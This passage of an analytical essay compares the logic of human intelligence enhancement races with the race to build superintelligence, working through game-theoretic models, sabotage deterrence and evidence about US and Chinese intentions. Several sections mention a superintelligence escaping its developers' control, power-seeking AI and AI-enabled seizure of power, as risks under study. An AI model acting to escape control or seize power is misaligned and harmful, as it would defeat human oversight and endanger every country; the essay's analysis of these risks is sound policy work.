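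He also applies the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised. He argues that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk from AGI, and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help. But less intelligent people would presumably take longer to build AGI, so lowering intelligence might reduce the risk.

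Timing is the biggest difficulty. In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), Benson-Tilsen admits that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years, but he thinks nobody should be more than about 80% confident that AGI will come that soon. He also thinks that today's AI mostly copies skills from human examples, and that AI that writes code won't much speed up the most important research. METR's findings at Anthropic count against that last claim, although its tests of judgement give him some support.

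He also calculates what earlier enhancement would be worth. Suppose there is a constant chance *h* each year that AGI arrives, and that work done now would let enhanced people remove the danger in 40 years instead of 50. The benefit is the probability that AGI arrives between those two dates:

(1 − *h*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *h*)⁵⁰.

The benefit is about 5 percentage points if the chance each year is 5%, and about 1 point if it is 10%. One point would matter a great deal if human survival were at stake. But with a 20% chance each year, the benefit falls to about a hundredth of a point. The calculation also assumes that the enhanced people would succeed.

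If AGI is close, Benson-Tilsen's main hope is a pause in its development, which he calls the top priority in *New cause area: human intelligence amplification*. Enhancement would then be a way to use the extra time. The pause would have to be very long, because he wants far larger gains than today's embryo selection offers, through eggs and sperm grown from stem cells and repeated rounds of selection or editing. Scientists would first have to make these methods work in people, and the children would then need 15 to 20 years to grow up. Rival countries would have to hold back on AI throughout, so anyone who thinks such an agreement can't be trusted will see the plan as hopeless.

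Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to do it. Without such a project, he doubts that adult methods would be ready any sooner. Geneticists can learn from the DNA of living people, but researchers trying to improve adult brains have to test each method on volunteers and wait months or years for a result. He thinks each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes in brain-computer interfaces could take several years.

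He also points out that very few people work on this, and asks whether a newcomer would rather be the 3,000th person in AI safety or the third speeding up human intelligence amplification. That is a fair reason for a few donors to support the research in case AGI arrives late, but not to rely on it, since extra money can't make the children grow up faster.

### How AI and enhancement could help each other

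AI could make genetic enhancement more powerful. In The New Atlantis, Drexel describes Evo 2, a model trained on almost 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world, which has shown promise in predicting which mutations contribute to diseases such as cancer. Other models design gene-editing proteins that make fewer unwanted cuts. But to predict intelligence, researchers mainly need DNA and test results from many more people. A better model might get more out of the same data, but it wouldn't make enhanced children grow up any faster.

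AI has already greatly improved our ability to read brain signals. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford used a neural network to turn a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, which is still slower than ordinary conversation at about 160.

Brain research might also improve AI. Staff at NSCEB, the US biotechnology commission, write that brain data from BCIs could help train the next generation of AI models and bring "enormous advantages for AI development". If so, a state might start a BCI programme to get ahead in AI, even if the implants didn't benefit their users.

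The staff paper gives little support for this. It cites no study in which brain data improved a general AI model, and its detailed proposals are for databases to support neuroscience and better BCIs. That narrower use is quite plausible, since a model trained on many people's brain signals should be better at decoding a new person's.

Other research provides some evidence for the broader claim. In 2024 Omer Moussa and colleagues further trained speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories, and the models improved on several language tests. But these models were far smaller than the leading ones, which already learn from trillions of words, and the result doesn't show that brain data would give a country an important lead. The study used ordinary scanners, so a government could pursue the idea without brain implants.

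## What does the argument show about the race to build AI?

Politicians and company executives now apply the argument about enhancement to AI with few changes. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. States have so far had little reason to fear a rival's enhanced citizens, but could have much more reason to fear its AI. The winner might also be unable to control the AI it builds, a danger that hardly arises with drugs or embryos.

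### The premises applied to AI

| Premise | Strength for AI compared with enhancement |
|---|---|
| 1. Users gain an advantage | Much stronger |
| 2. Rivals notice | Stronger for whether a rival has a programme, but its progress is hard to measure |
| 3. Rivals cannot tolerate falling behind | Stronger if leads last, weaker if rivals can copy quickly |
| 4. Nobody can trust an agreement | Weaker for now, because very large projects are hard to hide, but cheating would do more harm |

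Choosing the best of ten embryos might add five IQ points to a child who will start work in twenty years. A company that finishes training an AI model can run copies of it on all its chips the same day. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare a large number of AI agents to a skilled workforce. If they are right, a country's power will depend on how good its AI is and how many chips it has.

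That supports premise 1, but applying the argument to a race to superintelligence requires the stronger claim that the first state to get there would gain a decisive military advantage. According to Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, the AI would have to improve too suddenly for rivals to keep up, and it would have to protect its owner from nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that an AI might locate missile submarines and mobile launchers, or design an effective missile defence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that James Fearon, whose arms-race model appeared earlier, thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. Nobody can test the stronger claim yet, so it is plausible but unproven.

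Premise 2 is easier to check for AI than for enhancement drugs. Satellites can detect a huge data centre under construction, but a warehouse of pills looks like any other warehouse. Progress in AI is harder to observe. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A government may therefore know that its rival has a large project without knowing how close it is to success.

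The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A thief with enough chips can run a stolen AI model at once, whereas an embryo programme is slow to copy. But even when two countries' systems perform similarly on tests, one country can be much more powerful if it can run far more copies. Short delays also matter more when a technology improves quickly. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a country six months behind has AI that can handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader's. If AI also speeds up AI research, the lead could grow, and waiting to copy would no longer be safe.

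On premise 4, Katzke and Futerman draw on work by political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. An arms agreement is most likely to succeed if inspectors can tell military from civilian uses, and if the technology isn't so widespread in the economy and the armed forces that inspections expose other secrets. AI in general meets neither condition well. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would do better, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would depend on it before it existed. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts is less hopeful, warning that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Better algorithms could also let smaller data centres do the same work. For now, though, a giant AI project would be harder for a state to hide than embryo selection, which leaves no trace in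 an individual child.

Private firms are also far more important in AI than in human enhancement. The embryo-editing company Preventive has raised nearly $30 million, while AI Impacts estimates that annual funding for AI was already around $100 billion in 2023. AI companies would compete for customers even if China had no AI industry. However, Premise 4 is weak for competition among American companies, because one government can regulate them all.

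The possibility of losing control of AI changes the argument most. If a stimulant has bad side effects, the army that issues it suffers most of the harm. A superintelligence that escaped control could harm every country, including those that had refused to build one. A state that abstains is therefore still at risk if its rival goes ahead, and a state that wins the race might not get the benefits it wanted.

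### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how competition could make such an accident more likely. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

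A team scores 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of hostility between teams. It ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows its own skill or the other's. If both choose full safety, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 to it. The cut also adds a 1% risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, so the expected loss is half as large, 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety.

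As both teams cut further, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is less likely to work. At *s* = 0.5, another cut of 0.01 gains 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, and costs 0.005. The teams stop there, with a 50% chance of disaster. In general, when nobody knows anyone's skill, the risk is

1 − μ/(*en*),

or zero if μ is at least *en*.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

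| Teams and hostility | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and greater hostility both raise the risk in this table. (Adding teams can lower the risk if skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own skill, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took large risks.) Hostility has the largest effect when there are two teams and they know nothing about skill, even their own. Halving hostility halves the value of beating the other team, so the first small cut in safety is no longer worth the added risk.

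More surprisingly, knowledge of skill makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety. When everyone's skill is public, the leader knows exactly how many precautions it can take without letting the second team overtake it. Its safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, so a leader with a very narrow lead takes almost no precautions.

The inspectors that Katzke and Futerman have in mind would check whether a forbidden AI project exists, whereas the model is about knowing how good each team is. Ideally, an inspection could do that without revealing much about a team's abilities, so the model doesn't necessarily count against letting states inspect each other's AI projects. But if states are going to race regardless, better information about who is ahead could be dangerous.

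The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows the right value of μ. If skill counted for twice as much (μ = 2), two hostile teams that knew nothing about skill would take no risks. The model also doesn't let teams choose whether to race, only how, a limitation it shares with Klerx's model when the powers spend their full budgets. It is therefore a better guide to what happens among AI companies once they are competing than to whether two governments should start.

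### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman do ask whether to start racing. They accept two assumptions that advocates of racing need: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that, if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous for three reasons.

The first danger is war, because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to attack the rival's data centres before the work is finished. There are three ways to avoid this, and none is reassuring. The state might not realise what is at stake, but then it isn't racing. The rival's project might stay secret, but that is unlikely for something so large. Or the state might expect to win the race itself, which means that the race is too close for either side to spend time on safety.

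The second danger is losing control of the AI. An AI that could defeat any army could presumably defeat its owner's army too. If it gained its advantage through a sudden leap in ability, its developers would also have had little time to find ways to control it.

Third, whoever controlled the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A company, a project leader or a few security officials could then seize power, which would defeat the purpose of a race to protect democracy.

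Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would rather nobody built superintelligence, though each would race if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Even an inspection system that often missed cheating could give a state that much confidence.

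That threshold is so low because being left behind is only 1 point worse than racing together. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, being left behind could be terrible. If it were worth −50 instead of 0 and the other numbers stayed the same, a state would need to be about 86% sure that its rival wouldn't race. Katzke and Futerman could reply that racing together might be almost as terrible, which would lower the threshold. The required level of trust therefore depends on how much worse being left behind is than racing together, which their argument doesn't establish.

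One of their own examples shows the difficulty. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. The United States will therefore build. An agreement would change its mind only if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

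The paper is most persuasive against people who say both that superintelligence would decide the balance of power and that racing to build it is the safe choice. Its argument applies less to a government that doubts superintelligence would be so decisive but wants better AI for its economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

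### How likely must disaster be?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, shows how the game changes with the risk of disaster. In Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, building AI costs a player 1. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each player 10. The average payoffs are:

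| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each player wants to do whatever the other does, so this is an assurance game. If the chance of disaster is below 45%, building alone is worth more than 0 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is above 90%, neither player should build, even if the other does.

At the time, according to Grace, the median machine-learning researcher surveyed put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5% to 10%. With these payoffs, a risk so far below 45% would support the usual picture of an arms race. But these payoffs make human extinction no worse than losing everything to a rival. If the loss from a disaster were 100 instead of 10, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%, which is within the researchers' range. Two governments with the same estimate of the risk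 could therefore be in different games, depending on how much worse they think extinction is than defeat.

The upper threshold stays at 90% however bad the disaster is. If B builds anyway, A faces the same disaster whether or not A builds, but building at least keeps A from losing everything to B. Fear of extinction can make a state want an agreement, but in this game it doesn't give the state a reason to hold back alone.

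### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give "a decisive military advantage", and he feared that a dictatorship that had it could rule permanently. He therefore wanted the United States to get far enough ahead that it could slow down at the critical moment and use part of its lead to work on safety. He thought it could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

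The public-information version of Armstrong's model gives this some support. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.8 without falling behind, while one that is 0.1 ahead can choose only 0.1. If some state is going to build superintelligence, a large lead for a careful country could be safer than a close contest. The argument requires only that China will continue if the United States stops, not that China is especially reckless.

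The argument also depends on the lead lasting. Katzke and Futerman think foreign spies could steal the trained model, as Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. If theft is easy, the United States would pay for much of China's progress. Strict security might prevent theft, but a rival that then couldn't catch up would have more reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume China would neither start a war to stop the Americans nor refuse the terms they later imposed. They also doubt that the Trump administration cares enough about alignment to give up part of a lead for it. This is a serious problem for the plan because, although a lead makes it possible to slow down, every month spent on safety shrinks that lead.

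Grace describes another model where slowing down is best even though the rival is going as fast as it can. Each player divides its effort between safety and speed. AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of leaving the world stuck with a mediocre future. The rival is slightly more likely than the player to misuse a success, and a player who works only on safety is certain to lose the race. But half of the player's safety work also protects the rival's AI. Grace finds that the player should put all its effort into safety, because a safer AI built by the rival is better than an unsafe one of its own.

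This depends heavily on the rival using the research, and on a victory by the rival not being much worse than a victory by one's own side. Someone who expects a Chinese victory to mean permanent tyranny would choose different numbers and get a different answer. Grace acknowledges that the models probably aren't very good, and uses them mainly to show that the case for racing isn't obvious.

Racing is therefore easiest to defend when a state has good evidence that its rival won't stop, and when the state itself can keep its lead and would use it for safety. Advocates of the United States racing have to show that all three conditions hold, and the first is in doubt.

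### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (founder of Scale AI) propose a way to discourage racing that doesn't require trust. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project. They could secretly interfere with its training runs, attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

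Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To make these relations more stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities, letting rivals see more of what happens inside them, and making clear how each side would escalate. They also want states to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to strengthen their own economies and armed forces with AI.

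Sabotage could change the game by making it less attractive to race alone. With the payoffs in Grace's first table but a 10% chance of disaster, building alone is worth 7. If sabotage only stopped the project, the builder would lose the 1 it had spent, so the rival would have to succeed more than seven times out of eight to make racing alone unattractive. If the attack also did 5 points of other damage, a success rate of about 54% would be enough. Sabotage therefore has to be very reliable or quite destructive to deter a builder, and a destructive attack is more likely to start a war.

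Katzke and Futerman argue that the same possibility of attack is a reason not to race. A rival might strike in the mistaken belief that a limited attack wouldn't lead to nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that leaders will anticipate this and restrain themselves. Both may be right at different times, since the threat of attack can prevent most reckless projects and still lead to war over one of them.

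Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would start a war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, so they might not attack in time. They might become willing to attack if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The risk of war would be greater in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

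There is also no obvious point at which ordinary AI research becomes a bid for dominance. A state might sabotage a commercial project by mistake, or wait until sabotage could no longer work. MAIM might give states more time, but they would still need to agree on which projects are acceptable.

### Who says there is a race?

American officials and technology companies openly describe AI as a race. In September 2026 *The New York Times* quoted President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. The previous month Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for policies that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In 2025 OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

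Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find that China isn't obviously speaking or acting in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, so its public position may be changing. China could also have a secret project, although the data centres would be hard to hide.

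China competes with the United States in AI, but a country can want good AI for its factories, hospitals and army without trying to build something that would dominate the world. Advocates of racing often treat evidence of ordinary competition as evidence of a race to superintelligence, much as others treat Chinese research on brain-computer interfaces as evidence of enhanced soldiers.

American policy doesn't entirely fit a race either. The US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and now allows Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Because American companies also want to beat one another, they would probably do much of their spending even without a Chinese rival, and that spending wouldn't meet Huntington's test for an arms race.

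Talk of a race can still change policy. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a ...". That May, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, though it didn't become law. Supporters had warned that the country would lose to China without the ban.

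Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the countries are competing, but thinks deregulation wouldn't help one of them win, for three reasons. Rivals catch up within months, so the advantage doesn't last. Clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty. And weaker oversight would make a country less safe by making it easier to spread disinformation, develop biological weapons and eventually deploy AI that nobody can control.

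The third reason is the strongest, because it applies even if the country wins the race. The strength of the second depends on the rule. Much of the research on how regulation affects innovation is about environmental law, and we can learn little about a rule that delays an AI model for six months from one that made car companies design cleaner engines. The first reason is good evidence against permanent sacrifices for a brief lead, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a few months could be decisive.

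Abiri also argues that the idea persists because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. Their interests are a reason to check what they say about China, but they don't make it false, since a company can benefit from a real threat.

Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of an AI race could cause one. If American leaders keep saying they are racing for dominance, China may decide it has to race too. In the assurance game, this would make each side more suspicious of the other. Chinese advocates of superintelligence could also use American speeches to win support, much as Soviet telepathy researchers used the *Nautilus* story.

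The paper's title refers to three risks of racing: losing, starting a war and losing control of AI. A war could start with an attack on data centres, but also because states in a hurry let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, or because two states that can't measure each other's AI both expect to win. On losing control, the paper cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This suggests that the worry extends beyond a few critics, though the 40% is a share of researchers, not the probability of a catastrophe.

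Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on safety and share the results, even if China doesn't reciprocate. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been terrible for both countries. Sharing a way to control AI could be worthwhile for the same reason. Like better schools after Sputnik, it would still be useful if the rival turned out not to be racing. But researchers would have to be careful, because some methods for controlling AI might also make it more capable.

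### What genetic restraint shows about AI

Grace uses human genetic engineering as evidence that the world could slow AI down. She argues more broadly that people make real choices about technology, and that economic pressure is weaker than many assume. She lists valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns have slowed, including nuclear power, some vaccine trials and the genetic modification of humans. She finds the last example notable because it would make countries more competitive, yet many have barely pursued it, though they never explicitly agreed to hold back.

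Grace is right that governments have held back, but it is less clear that they gave up a competitive advantage, since embryo selection offers a country so little and editing isn't yet safe. Their restraint therefore doesn't show that they could resist a large and immediate gain.

AI Impacts looked at three cases where more was at stake. Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, yet opposition from scientists and campaigners has largely prevented even small experiments. Safety rules have made nuclear plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but no one ran such a trial until several vaccines had been approved in the usual way.

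These cases are better evidence for Grace than embryo selection is. They show that public opinion, scientists' disapproval and regulation can hold back technologies worth enormous sums. But AI Impacts points out that most of the benefits would have gone to society at large, so it is hard to say who had a strong incentive to develop them, whereas a company that builds better AI can sell it. Restraint on reflecting sunlight also came early, when few scientists worked on the subject, while many thousands of people have already built careers in AI.

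Critics of Grace's comparison add that AI pays off far sooner than genetic enhancement, since an AI company can earn money from a new model within weeks. AI also isn't associated with eugenics, as genetic enhancement is. The chips used for AI also run video games and ordinary software, so a taboo on dangerous AI would have to apply to some uses of the chips but not others.

These strong replies remove most of the reasons why governments have left embryo selection alone, leaving the fear of harm. Grace compares this kind of restraint to not eating sand. People don't need a treaty to stop them because they don't want to eat it. If leaders became convinced that superintelligence would probably kill them, they would have a similar reason not to build it. Few seem convinced now, and showing that a future AI would be dangerous is harder than showing that a gene edit has gone wrong.

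A ban on AI would also have to work better than a ban on embryo editing. If one clinic breaks the rules and produces ten edited babies, the balance of power stays the same, but everyone could suffer if one company builds an AI that it can't control. AI Impacts therefore warns that restricting AI only as successfully as nuclear power has been restricted might not be enough.

States' restraint over genetic enhancement refutes the general claim that they must adopt every technology that might make them more competitive. But we can't infer from this, or from the RAF's long refusal of Benzedrine, how likely states are to hold back from AI. Britain could easily have reversed the RAF's policy, but a state that fell behind in AI might not be able to recover so quickly.

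It also doesn't follow that the United States and China must enhance their citizens if they start racing to build superintelligence. The case for an AI race depends on software that improves within months and runs in thousands of copies, and no pill, implant or embryo test has those properties.

The history of enhancement is more useful as a warning to check the evidence about what a rival is doing. The belief that the Soviet Union was ahead helped keep American psychic research going for 23 years. Before the United States races to build superintelligence because of China, it should find out whether China is trying to build it too. If China isn't, an American race could give it a reason to start.
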